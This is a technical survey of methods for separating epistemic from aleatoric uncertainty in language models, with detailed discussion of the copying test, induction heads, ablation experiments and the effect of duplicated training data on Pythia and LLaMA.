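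They also made the task harder by splitting each class at random into three, which added aleatoric uncertainty, and by scrambling the central pixels, which added epistemic uncertainty. Each cell in the table gives the estimated epistemic variance, then the actual squared error, both summed over classes. The last column uses p(1 − p), which would be the right variance if every image had only one possible label.

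| Task | Pair-trained network | Ensemble of eight | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.054 / 0.052 | 0.014 / 0.053 | 0.142 / 0.065 |
| Split classes | 0.032 / 0.028 | 0.007 / 0.027 | 0.574 / 0.034 |
| Scrambled pixels | 0.280 / 0.286 | 0.028 / 0.289 | 0.354 / 0.314 |
| Both | 0.153 / 0.150 | 0.014 / 0.148 | 0.682 / 0.161 |

The pair-trained network, the better of the two tested, came close to the actual error every time. Its estimate correctly rose when the pixels were scrambled but not when the classes were split. The ensemble underestimated its error by a factor of roughly four to ten. Pair training did not reduce accuracy on the original task, where the network and the ensemble both reached 94.9 per cent. The middle two rows each come from a single training run, while the other two are averages over eight runs.

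The second experiment used language. Johnson and colleagues trained a 19-million-parameter transformer to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with a randomly chosen true statement. Each training example contained two independent statements about the same digit. Early digits came up more often, so the model learned those but not the later ones. The table shows the probability of some of the model's statements before and after it saw each one as a hint.

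| Digit of π | Statement | Before | After | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 236th (learned) | "That's eight" | 5.7% | 5.5% | 1.0 |
| 2,506th (not learned) | "That's an even number" | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0.53 |
| 2,506th (not learned) | "Sure, that's six" | 0.8% | 3.2% | 0.25 |
| 2,506th (not learned) | "That's spelled S E V E N" | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.09 |

All four statements start with a low probability, partly because an answer can be phrased in many ways. The hint barely changes the prediction for the learned digit. For the other digit, confidence is close to one half for "an even number" and close to one tenth for "seven", roughly what you would expect from guessing a digit.

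Over the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually a little below 1 − C, as the theory predicts. Filtering by C also kept more answers, and fewer false ones, than filtering by probability or by agreement among samples. But C sometimes exceeded 1, which can't happen in a calibrated model, and in rare cases it reached 10,000 or more. Most of these outliers were mistakes or malformed sentences that the model sampled as a first answer and then did not repeat. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting answers whose C is far from 1 in either direction.

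In the third experiment, a transformer with 85 million parameters learned to imitate experts crossing a grid with a frozen lake. The experts always knew which patch of the lake was unsafe, but the model could see the patch only half the time. Each training pair contained two expert paths for the same unsafe patch. When the patch was hidden, paths across the lake received low confidence, and a filter on C kept only the paths around the lake. Johnson and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and show sample paths.

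### Copies in ordinary training text

The two experts in the frozen-lake task both knew where the unsafe patch was, so its position counted as something the model could know. Johnson and colleagues generalise from this that information two answers share counts as knowable, while anything that varies independently between them counts as chance. They see this as a strength because a developer can set the boundary between the two by choosing whom to ask.

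Nobody sets that boundary for text from the web. Two encyclopedias that independently describe Vänern will agree on the country but probably not on the wording, while two copies of one article agree on everything, including word choices that could easily have been different. A model trained on many copies should therefore predict that a second "Sweden has beautiful" will end exactly as the first did, even though another writer might have chosen a different word. In pair prediction, copying makes that word choice a fact to be learned rather than a matter of taste.

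Johnson and colleagues warn that their method may not apply without independent answers. In the extreme case, training uses the same measurement as both answers. For models that predict real numbers, such as laboratory measurements, *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) proves that the covariance then equals the total variance and no longer separates its two parts.

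The equivalent for words is that p₂(y | y) becomes 1. V is then p₁(y) × [1 − p₁(y)], and C is p₁(y), so the hint adds nothing to the model's original probability. The last column of the image table uses this formula, which gave 0.574 for split classes, while the actual squared error was 0.034.

Real text lies between the extremes. If a share d of the pairs are copies and the rest are independent, the same algebra gives, for any one answer,

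measured variance = epistemic variance + d × aleatoric variance

With no copies, the measured variance is 0 for a fair coin and 0.16 for the mixture of biased coins. With d = 0.9, the variances are 0.225 and 0.241, so the two cases look almost the same.

### A toy model of copied passages

A simple model shows what copied passages would do to the copying test. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for LLaMA or Pythia. Suppose that a passage in the prompt begins again. With probability d it is a copy, which always repeats the hint. Otherwise it is an independent passage, which repeats the hint with probability q. A well-calibrated model should then repeat the hint with probability

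d + (1 − d)q

Let q be 0.95 for a missing fact, since an independent source would nearly always agree, and 0.25 for an open choice.

| d | Missing fact | Open choice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.250 | 0.700 |
| 0.5 | 0.975 | 0.625 | 0.350 |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.925 | 0.070 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

With d = 0, the test works as intended, and a cutoff of 0.6 perfectly separates open choices from missing facts. The synthetic bit-string task from the paper that introduced the copying test resembles this case, because it drew a new random answer each time an open question appeared. With d = 0.9, the model copies nearly every hint, so the same cutoff would classify every open choice as a missing fact.

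The AUROC, however, would not change, because for any fixed d below 1 a higher q still gives a higher chance of repetition. The same is true if the score is entropy. If the remaining probability at d = 0.9 falls on a single other token, the entropies are about 0.05 bits for the missing fact and 0.38 bits for the open choice. Strong copying that affects all prompts equally therefore can't explain why the test fails on Pythia.

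The AUROC falls only if the tendency to copy varies between prompts by more than the remaining gap between missing facts and open choices. Suppose an odd phrase lowers the chance of repetition by 0.1 on some prompts. At d = 0, the chance for a missing fact would drop from 0.95 to 0.85, still far above the 0.25 for an open choice. At d = 0.9, it would drop from 0.995 to 0.895, below the 0.925 for an open choice.

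Such variation is plausible because d should depend on the text. A passage that reads like a software licence is more likely to be a copy than one that reads like a diary. An open choice with d = 0.99 has a 0.9925 chance of being repeated, higher than the 0.985 for a missing fact with d = 0.7. With these values of q, an open choice can be more likely to be repeated than a missing fact only if its d is above about 0.93, so uneven copying is a problem only where copying is already very strong.

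The toy model leaves two explanations for why the test fails on Pythia. Copying may be strong and vary across prompts, or the models may never have learned to copy facts more readily than open choices, so that q is about the same for both. Measuring repetition probabilities for individual prompts, with the same hints placed in different contexts, would help tell these apart. If the first explanation is right, prompts that encourage copying to a similar degree should still show a difference between facts and open choices.

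### Uncertainty about the task in the prompt

Another approach needs no paired training data but relies on an assumption about in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from worked examples placed before a new question in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (Chung, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from the hypothesis that the model infers a hidden concept from the examples, as a Bayesian statistician would. Under this hypothesis, the formula that splits entropy into an average entropy (aleatoric) and a mutual information (epistemic) applies with concepts in place of model parameters. One trained model is enough because the competing hypotheses are about the task, not the parameters.

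The change also narrows the epistemic term to uncertainty about the task, which more examples could remove. If a model has never learned which country Vänern is in, examples about other lakes will make the task clearer without supplying the answer. The labels also depend on what the method varies. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an approach that varies the context to produce different interpretations of a question. In that approach, the mutual-information term measures disagreement between interpretations and counts as aleatoric.

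*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of a model's uncertainty is aleatoric and how much is epistemic by adding carefully chosen auxiliary queries. These work like the glance at a neighbour's paper, except that the extra information comes from a different question on the same task. Under the Bayesian hypothesis, this information can't reduce uncertainty more than knowing the concept itself would, so the uncertainty that remains is an upper bound on the aleatoric part. Subtracting it from the total gives a lower bound on the epistemic part.

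Chung and colleagues instead read the model's activations, so their test is not behavioural. They find the 20 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that matter most for the task, add up those heads' activations at the last token of the prompt, and insert the sum about a third of the way up the network. They treat the resulting prediction as that of a model that has settled on one concept. The entropy of this prediction is their estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and they count the rest of the total entropy as epistemic.

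The split was tested by varying one kind of uncertainty at a time. Wrong labels in the examples should raise the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. In 16 of the 25 combinations of five models and five datasets, that estimate followed the share of wrong labels more closely than total entropy did. On multiple-choice questions about word categories, its rank correlation with the share of wrong labels was 0.80 on Llama 2 70B, against 0.73 for total entropy. On Llama 2 7B, the correlations were only 0.17 and 0.18, respectively.

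Rewording the question and inserting stray characters should leave the aleatoric estimate unchanged. Its correlation with the amount of disturbance was 0.03 on Llama 2 70B, close to the ideal of zero. On Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.29, nearly the same as for total entropy, so the method did not separate the two kinds of uncertainty on that model.

Model size also mattered within a single family. Chung and colleagues applied Jayasekera and colleagues' method to a simple classification task, using Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In models above about 7 billion parameters, wrong labels mainly raised the aleatoric estimate. In smaller models, both the aleatoric and epistemic estimates changed.

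Dropping the need for paired data introduces other conditions that may hold for one model but not another. The model has to be good enough at in-context learning for the Bayesian description to fit. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the link between their inserted vectors and Bayesian inference is indirect, and that the layer and number of heads need tuning for each model.

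## Induction heads and the strength of copying in different models

The copying test fails on Pythia because the models repeat their context regardless of the prompt. One possible cause is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. Unusually strong induction heads might override what Pythia has learned about which sentences have only one ending. Researchers have measured these heads in many models, including Pythia and several versions of Llama, though usually to explain in-context learning rather than uncertainty tests.

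### The induction circuit, step by step

A transformer keeps a vector for each token and updates it layer by layer. An attention head takes information from the vectors of earlier tokens and adds it to the current token's vector. One set of the head's weights determines which tokens it attends to, and another determines what it adds.

Copying takes two heads in different layers, as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Consider the text "Lake Vänern froze. Lake", with each word as one token:

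1. In an early layer, a previous-token head adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it. The vector for "Vänern" now includes the information that "Lake" came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head is at the final "Lake". It searches for a token that followed an earlier "Lake", and finds "Vänern".
3. The induction head attends to "Vänern" and raises its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

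A one-layer model can't do this, because the second head needs the first head's output. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. Once the model has produced "Vänern", the same circuit promotes "froze", so the model can repeat a whole passage.

In the copying test, an induction head at the end of the repeated passage attends to the hint and raises its probability. The three steps are the same whether the hint supplies a missing fact or one of many acceptable words. If a model copies selectively, either something else must adjust the circuit or the heads must do more than follow this simple rule. Olsson and colleagues do find that heads which copy literally can also complete patterns whose tokens are similar but not identical.

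### Three measures of copying

The prefix-matching score measures how strongly a head attends to the right place when random text repeats. Random tokens are useful because knowledge of language doesn't help to predict them. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, take 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, and repeat them as r′₁ to r′₅₀. For each head h, the score is

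score(h) = (1/50) Σᵢ Aₕ(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁)

Here Aₕ(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁) is the share of the head's attention from the second occurrence of a token to the token that followed the first occurrence. In "cup tax owl cup tax owl", suppose a head's attention from the second "cup" to the first "tax" is 0.9, from the second "tax" to the first "owl" is 0.8, and from the second "owl" to the second "cup" is 0.7. Its score on this sequence is the mean, 0.8. Yin and Steinhardt average this score over 1,000 sequences.

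*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) uses a similar score. In Llama-3-8B, about 3 per cent of the heads scored 0.3 or more, and some scored as high as 0.98.

The score measures where a head attends but not what it writes, so a head could attend to the right token and barely change that token's logit. It is measured on random text, which contains no facts, so it can't show whether a model copies facts more readily than open choices. The score also requires attention weights, which purely recurrent models don't have.

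The score can also overlook heads that copy whole words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads from concept induction heads. When a model is about to copy "windowpane", which Llama-2-7b splits into three tokens, the token heads attend to "window" and the concept heads attend to the last token, "ane", which holds information about the whole word. The prompts in the copying test are ordinary sentences, so a model could copy some hints by either route.

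Logit attribution measures what a head writes. The final vector at each position is the sum of what all the components have added, and the model multiplies it by a set of weights for each token to get the logits. Multiplying a single head's output oₕ by those weights gives the head's direct contribution to each logit. Researchers usually compare two tokens:

contribution(h) = w_copy · oₕ − w_other · oₕ

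A head favours the copied token, here the hint, when it adds more to that token's logit than to its rival's. If it adds 2.0 to the hint's logit and 0.5 to the rival's, the difference of 1.5 multiplies the odds of the hint over the rival by about 4.5.

This calculation misses effects that pass through later components. A previous-token head may contribute almost nothing directly, even though the induction head can't work without it. The calculation also usually treats the final normalisation step as fixed, although some neurons act mainly by changing it.

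Repeated-sequence accuracy measures the combined effect of all the model's components. The tester shows the model a random sequence twice and counts how often its top prediction is right during the second copy. Feucht and colleagues' "nonsense copying" task is similar. Accuracy can't distinguish a model that gives each repeated token a probability of 0.6 from one that gives it 0.99, and that difference matters for the copying test because the test uses entropy. Like the prefix-matching score, accuracy doesn't measure selectivity.

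### What happens when researchers remove the heads

A high score doesn't prove that a head causes copying. To check, researchers ablate heads, often by replacing each head's output with its average over other text. Crosbie and Shutova did this in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, which belongs to another family but has a similar architecture. The top-scoring 1 per cent of heads is about 10 heads in Llama-3-8B and 23 in InternLM2-20B.

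In their letter tasks, each model saw ten labelled sequences and classified a new one. In the repetition task, the model had to judge whether a sequence alternated two letters, as in X H X H. In the recursion task, it had to judge whether a sequence repeated one letter after a different first letter, as in V D D D. The labels were the meaningless words "Foo" and "Bar". Guessing gives about 50 per cent accuracy.

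| Model | Task | Intact | Top 1% ablated | Top 3% ablated | Random 3% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| InternLM2-20B | Repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B | Recursion | 88.5 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 85.1 |

The random heads came from the same layers, so the location of the ablated heads doesn't explain the difference. In another test, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place and only stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same kind as the current one. Doing this to the top 3 per cent of heads cut accuracy on the repetition task to 58.7 per cent in Llama and 61.2 per cent in InternLM2. The attention pattern therefore accounts for much of the effect.

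Ablating a few induction heads can sharply reduce a model's ability to recognise patterns. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) tested LLaMA-3.1-8B on similar tasks. Ablating one induction head made little difference, but ablating three or more reduced the share of patterned letter sequences that the model recognised by about 76 percentage points. Llama 2 13B behaved similarly, while Qwen2.5-7B changed more gradually. Some of LLaMA-3.1-8B's outputs broke down altogether as more heads were ablated, so the largest losses may partly reflect general damage to the model.

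When Feucht and colleagues ablated 32 token induction heads in Llama-2-7b, the model could no longer copy a sentence exactly and paraphrased it instead. Ablating token heads ruined the copying of nonsense text but left translation intact, while ablating concept heads did the reverse. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating token heads gave less clear-cut results, so the division between token and concept heads may be less sharp in that model.

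Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads when a model learns a task from a few examples. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite". To find them, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples, inserted a head's average activation from unshuffled prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

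Yin and Steinhardt studied twelve models: seven from Pythia, four from GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. In seven of the twelve, the top 2 per cent of induction heads and the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads did not overlap. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads earlier in training. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models above 1 billion parameters fell about as little as with random ablations. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads reduced accuracy much more.

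This doesn't necessarily contradict Crosbie and Shutova, who did not separate the two kinds of head and used mostly artificial patterns. But a model's score on ordinary few-shot tasks is evidently a poor measure of how strong its induction heads are.

### Repetition in Gemma, Pythia and LLaMA

Feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately between rounds of attention, are also involved. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for neurons in these layers that become more active when a model starts repeating itself. They collected 1,000 texts in which each model had fallen into a loop and compared each neuron's average activation in the 30 tokens before and after the repetition began. They called the neurons with the largest increases repetition neurons.

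Switching these neurons off in texts that had looped cut the number of repetitive texts by up to 25 per cent, or 35 per cent with the best settings. Activating them produced more loops than activating random neurons. The neurons therefore contribute to repetition, but most of it continues without them.

Hiraoka and Inui compared which layers contain repetition neurons and induction heads in Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. In all three models, repetition neurons were most common in the last layer, with a smaller peak in the middle. In Gemma, both peaks coincided with peaks in the number of induction heads. In Pythia and LLaMA, the distributions of repetition neurons and induction heads across layers did not match closely.

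In this comparison, Gemma is the model whose copying components are arranged differently. If arrangement explained why the copying test failed on Pythia, we would expect Pythia to differ from LLaMA. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because a component's location does not indicate its strength. The LLaMA model is also much newer than the one on which the copying test worked, and the Pythia model is a deduplicated version.

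Repetition also doesn't always have the same cause. *Repetitions are not all alike* compared natural loops with loops prompted by repeated text, and examined the heads behind them in Pythia 1.4B. Both kinds of loop had identical output. The study used a trained variant of logit attribution to measure whether each head favoured the next token in the loop or its strongest rival.

Two heads, one in layer 4 and one in layer 9, promoted repetition in both natural and prompted loops. In the natural loops, they became most active only once the text contained two copies, which suggests that a loop can start through another mechanism and then trigger ordinary copying. Many other heads also contributed a little in the natural loops, and none strongly suppressed repetition. In the prompted loops, most heads had almost no effect, but several suppressed repetition more strongly with each cycle.

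The prompted loops are more like the copying test, although they have no separator. Pythia evidently contains heads that counteract copying, so its over-copying can't be due to a complete lack of them. These heads may be too weak, or they may respond to repetition in general instead of to what the sentence is about.

### Neurons that lower confidence on repeated text

The copying test scores a model by its entropy, which also depends on components that adjust confidence without changing the prediction. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found such components, called "entropy neurons", in the final layer of GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 2 7B.

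An entropy neuron writes mostly in directions that the output weights map close to zero, so it has little direct effect on any logit. But it makes the final vector longer, so the normalisation step scales the whole vector down more, which shrinks the differences between the logits. If three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, the entropy of their distribution is about 0.64 bits. Halving the logits raises the entropy to about 1.20 bits but leaves the tokens in the same order. Logit attribution that holds the normalisation step fixed would miss this effect.

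Stolfo and colleagues tested these neurons in GPT-2 Small by measuring entropy on 100 sequences, each made of 100 tokens of web text repeated once. Entropy fell sharply in the second copy, as expected. When they stopped one entropy neuron from rising above its first-copy average, entropy fell by up to a further 70 per cent. So this neuron normally keeps the model from becoming too confident that the repetition will continue.

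Induction heads help activate the neuron. Stolfo and colleagues forced the three strongest induction heads to attend only to the first token, which many heads attend to when they have nothing to copy. The neuron's activation dropped almost to its level during the first copy. In LLaMA, a second beginning-of-document token might also draw the induction heads' attention away from the hint, but nobody seems to have checked.

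Entropy neurons could introduce error into the copying test. Two models could copy a hint equally often but have different entropies because these neurons reduce confidence more in one model than in the other. Pythia also has entropy neurons, so a lack of them doesn't explain its low entropies. They may respond less to repeated text in Pythia than in LLaMA, but the detailed experiment on repetition covered only GPT-2 Small.

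### Copying from context against recalling a fact

When a prompt contradicts something the model has learned, copying and recall favour different answers. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) measured this conflict using prompts that state a false fact and then repeat the sentence without its ending. With a prompt like "Vänern is in Norway. Vänern is in", copying would favour "Norway" and recall would favour "Sweden". Apart from the missing separator, these prompts are arranged almost the same way as those in the copying test with a wrong hint.

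In GPT-2 Small, a few heads in the later layers largely determined which answer the model preferred. Some raised the logit of the false answer, while two others strongly favoured the true one. Surprisingly, both groups attended to the false answer in the prompt. The model preferred the true answer in only 4.13 per cent of cases, and ablating the two heads that favoured it cut this to 0.65 per cent.

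*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Small and Pythia 6.9B, with broadly the same results. It confirmed that the heads favouring the true answer do so by lowering the logit of the false one, without directly promoting the true one.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) also tested prompts that contained the true answer instead of the false one, and suggests that these heads may oppose copying in general rather than respond to knowledge. If so, strengthening them would help recall when the prompt is wrong but could hurt it when the prompt is right.

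The same study found that Pythia 6.9B relied more on recall than GPT-2 did. On prompts whose wording did not reveal the fact, Pythia chose the true answer about 30 per cent of the time, and about 40 per cent when the researchers strengthened the opposing heads. So Pythia doesn't copy every false statement, even though Ahdritz and colleagues saw verbatim repetition at every Pythia size in their test. The two results can be reconciled because the prompts in the first study concern facts the model could already answer correctly, whereas the copying test uses tokens the small model is uncertain about.

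That difference also limits what the competition experiments reveal about the copying test. The test works only if a model's resistance to a hint depends on what it knows, and an experiment that uses only known facts can't show whether resistance falls as knowledge weakens. It would help to sort facts by the probability that the model answers correctly without a hint, then measure how often it copies a false hint.

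Even a clear relationship in that experiment would cover only part of what the test requires. The test has to separate missing facts from open choices, and the model has no single strong answer of its own to compete with the hint in either case. General opposition to copying would raise the entropy in both cases without separating them.

### Do strong induction heads break the copying test?

If stronger induction heads explain why the test works worse on Pythia than on the original LLaMA, Pythia's heads should be stronger than LLaMA's at similar sizes. Across a larger set of models, the test's AUROC should fall as the heads' prefix-matching scores or direct contributions to the hint's logit rise. Weakening the heads in Pythia should make the test work better, and strengthening them in LLaMA should make it work worse.

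No study seems to have related the strength of a model family's induction heads to its AUROC on the copying test. Published work on the heads barely overlaps with work on the test, even in the models covered. Most head measurements come from Llama 2 or later, while the test's results come from the original LLaMA.

Some indirect evidence goes against the simplest version of the hypothesis. Removing the separators made the test fail on LLaMA 7B, but it didn't change the model's weights, so the heads had the same prefix-matching scores on random text. A difference in that measure of strength therefore can't have caused the drop. How much the heads respond to a particular prompt must matter as well.

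In the toy model of copied passages, strong copying made the ranking unreliable only when it also varied between prompts. Head strength could therefore contribute to the failure without being enough to cause it alone.

An ablation experiment on Pythia could settle much of this. Researchers would keep the same test tokens and labels, gradually scale down the outputs of the strongest induction heads, and rerun the test at each step. As a control, they would scale down random heads from the same layers. If the AUROC rose well above 0.5 only when the induction heads were weaker, copying had been preventing the test from detecting a real difference between facts and open choices. If the entropies rose but the AUROC stayed near 0.5, Pythia probably never learned to copy selectively, and weakening the heads would not make the test work. The experiment should also include concept induction heads,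 because Pythia's copying may use more than one route.

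## Repeated training data, deduplication and the habit of repeating

Induction heads form because copying helps a model predict its training text, so repetition in the corpus could explain why one model family copies more indiscriminately than another. Duplicated documents are an obvious possible cause for Pythia, whose standard models were trained on the Pile without deduplication. But a model learns different things from copies of a document scattered across a corpus than from phrases that recur within a single stretch of text.

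### Duplicated documents and recurring phrases

Suppose a software licence appears 100 times in a corpus. The copies usually end up in different training sequences, which the model processes separately. When it reaches the hundredth copy, the other 99 aren't in its context, so it can predict the text only from what earlier training left in its parameters, and this encourages the model to memorise the licence.

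Suppose an article mentions "Lake Vänern" ten times. After the first mention, the model can usually predict "Vänern" by copying it from earlier in the context window, so training on text with repetition within a context favours induction heads, the attention heads that do this copying.

A rough calculation suggests that duplicated documents seldom give a model practice in copying. Pythia's 300 billion training tokens make about 146 million sequences of 2,048 tokens. If 100 copies of a short document fall into these sequences at random, the chance that at least one of the 4,950 pairs of copies shares a sequence is about 1 in 30,000. A hundred thousand such documents would produce only three or four sequences with two copies. If the order of documents was close to random, Pythia had almost no chance to learn that a familiar opening after a separator begins another copy. It could have learned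 this from duplicates only if many of them were close together in the training order.

Deduplication generally removes copies of whole documents and leaves most recurring phrases in place. An article on Vänern, for example, keeps all ten mentions of the lake. Some methods also remove smaller pieces of text. LLaMA's developers removed duplicate lines from web pages, and some of those lines may have recurred within a page.

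*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) notes that even aggressive deduplication leaves near-duplicates and reworded templates in a corpus. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicate text from prompts, cites earlier findings that removing exact repeated passages cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold, and that a near-duplicate adds about 80% as much to memorisation as an exact copy.

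### Duplicated data can weaken copying

In the main experiment on duplication and copying, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, 2022) trained models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In the basic design, 90 per cent of the tokens were unique and 10 per cent were copies of a small sample. The researchers kept these shares fixed and varied the size of the sample. For example, a sample equal to 1 per cent of the training tokens appeared 10 times, and a sample equal to 0.01 per cent appeared 1,000 times.

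Repeating data hurt performance most when the number of repeats was intermediate. When a sample equal to 0.1 per cent of the training tokens appeared about 100 times, an 800-million-parameter model did about as well on held-out text as a normal model half its size. Performance was worst roughly when the model had memorised the repeated sample.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that memorising the sample pays off even though it makes the model worse at everything else. They measure performance by loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. An 800-million-parameter model typically has a loss of about 2.0, and a 400-million-parameter model about 2.2. Perfectly memorised text has a loss of 0. If memorising the repeated tenth reduces the larger model to the level of the smaller one on the rest, its average training loss is

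0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training favours the trade. With few repeats, the sample is too large to memorise, and with very many, it is so small that memorising it uses little of the model's capacity.

Repeated training data harmed copying more than general performance. To measure copying, Hernandez and colleagues computed the loss on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, repeated 11 times. With only 3 per cent repeated data, at the most harmful number of repeats, some models copied no better than models a third of their size trained without repeated data. On ordinary held-out text, the same share of repeated data reduced effective model size by at most a factor of 1.15. In two-layer models with 50 per cent repeated data, at the most harmful number of repeats, the loss did not fall at all from one copy of the paragraph to the next.

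Individual predictions show the same loss of copying. In a text that had already mentioned "Potters" several times, a normal one-layer model gave "ters" a probability above 97 per cent after "Pot". The model trained with 10 per cent repeated data gave it less than 4 per cent.

Prefix-matching scores also fell disproportionately when the share of repeated data was low. The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper reports two different reductions in effective model size at 3 per cent repeated data, 1.47-fold and twofold. Hernandez and colleagues also could not tell whether the induction heads had become less active or other heads were interfering with them.

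In these results, certain numbers of repeats push the model towards memorisation and make it worse at copying from context, so duplicated documents don't always make a model copy more. Pythia, by contrast, copies too much from context. However, the experiment does not closely match Pythia's training, because it repeated every duplicated document equally often, whereas a natural corpus mixes documents with two copies and documents with thousands.

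Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same peak in newer models with 34 to 344 million parameters. They trained the models on a deduplicated corpus to which they added exact copies, with repeated text again making up 10 per cent of the tokens. At the most harmful number of repeats, the largest model's loss was only as good as a model without repeated data would have reached with 67 per cent of the computation. They measured loss on held-out text and did not test copying.

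The number of repeats that did the most damage fell from about 1,400 for the smallest model to about 155 for the largest. Their fitted curve predicts a number near 700 for a model the size of Pythia 70M. It predicts a number near 40 for one the size of Pythia 1.4B, though that is well beyond the range they tested. If duplicates in the Pile had damaged Pythia in this way, the damage should vary a lot with model size, but Ahdritz and colleagues saw verbatim repetition at every size.

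Comparing EleutherAI's Pythia models trained on deduplicated data with those trained on the original data gives a rough check on the effect of duplication. However, *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) warns that the deduplicated models go through their smaller corpus about 1.45 times in training.

### Frequency and reliability of repeated word pairs

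For repetition within a context, the most precise evidence concerns pairs of adjacent tokens. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, define two quantities for a pair A B, such as "Lake Vänern":

- Frequency, P(A, B, …, A), is the share of tokens at which A returns after an earlier A B.
- Reliability, P(B | A, B, …, A), is the chance that B follows A again when A returns.

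If 100 of every 1,000 tokens are returns of this kind, the frequency is 0.1. If the earlier continuation follows again in 30 of those 100 cases, the reliability is 0.3.

Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real web pages, while setting frequency and reliability to chosen values. They trained a separate two-layer model on each of 60 combinations. Induction heads failed to form when either value was too low. The fitted boundary between success and failure is approximately

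reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

At a frequency of 0.1, heads need a reliability of about 0.37. At a frequency of 0.01, they need about 0.89.

Reliability matters more than frequency. Heads formed when frequency was 0.1 and reliability was 0.9, but not when the values were swapped, although 9 per cent of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases. Repeating a word often evidently does little to encourage copying if the word after it usually changes.

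On real web text, a larger share of training passages with repeated pairs led to stronger heads but had no significant effect on when they formed. The timing depended on the batch size B, which is the number of sequences the model processes before each update of its parameters, and on the context size C, the number of tokens in each sequence:

tokens seen before heads form = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

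The predicted timing correlated at 0.986 with the observed timing in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and including model size as a predictor did not improve the prediction. For Pythia, which was trained on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the predicted formation point is about 0.8 billion tokens, less than 0.3 per cent of its training. Late formation is therefore unlikely to explain Pythia's unusual copying.

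Batch size could still matter in another way, because larger batches led to weaker heads by the end of training. But Aoyama and colleagues trained their models on only 1 billion tokens, and the difference might disappear over Pythia's 300 billion.

Average reliability doesn't determine whether a model will copy selectively. Suppose that in two corpora, earlier text recurs equally often before names and before freely chosen words. In the first corpus, the earlier continuation follows again 95 per cent of the time for names and 25 per cent for the other words. In the second, it follows 60 per cent of the time for both. The average is 60 per cent in each corpus, enough for induction heads to form at any repetition frequency above about 0.03. Only the first corpus would train a model to give more weight to a hint about a name than to a hint about a matter of taste.

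### Training without a reward for copying

A more direct way to study the role of repetition is to stop rewarding it during training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, did this with a method called HAPAX, named after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. When a pair of adjacent tokens recurs in a training sequence, HAPAX leaves the second token of the recurring pair out of the loss. The model still receives the whole text as input, but if "Lake Vänern" appears twice, it isn't trained to predict the second "Vänern".

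The experiment is especially relevant to Pythia because it used Pythia's architecture, training settings and corpus. Şahin and colleagues trained two models of 1 billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile, one normally and one with HAPAX. HAPAX excluded a token from the loss if it completed a pair that had already appeared in the same sequence, which was true of 31.7 per cent of the tokens. Ordinary deduplication would leave most of these tokens in the corpus.

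By the end of training, the HAPAX model was 66 per cent less accurate than the normal model at continuing repeated random sequences. A stricter version also excluded pairs of similar tokens, such as the same word with and without a leading space. It left out 52.5 per cent of the tokens and reduced accuracy by 89 per cent.

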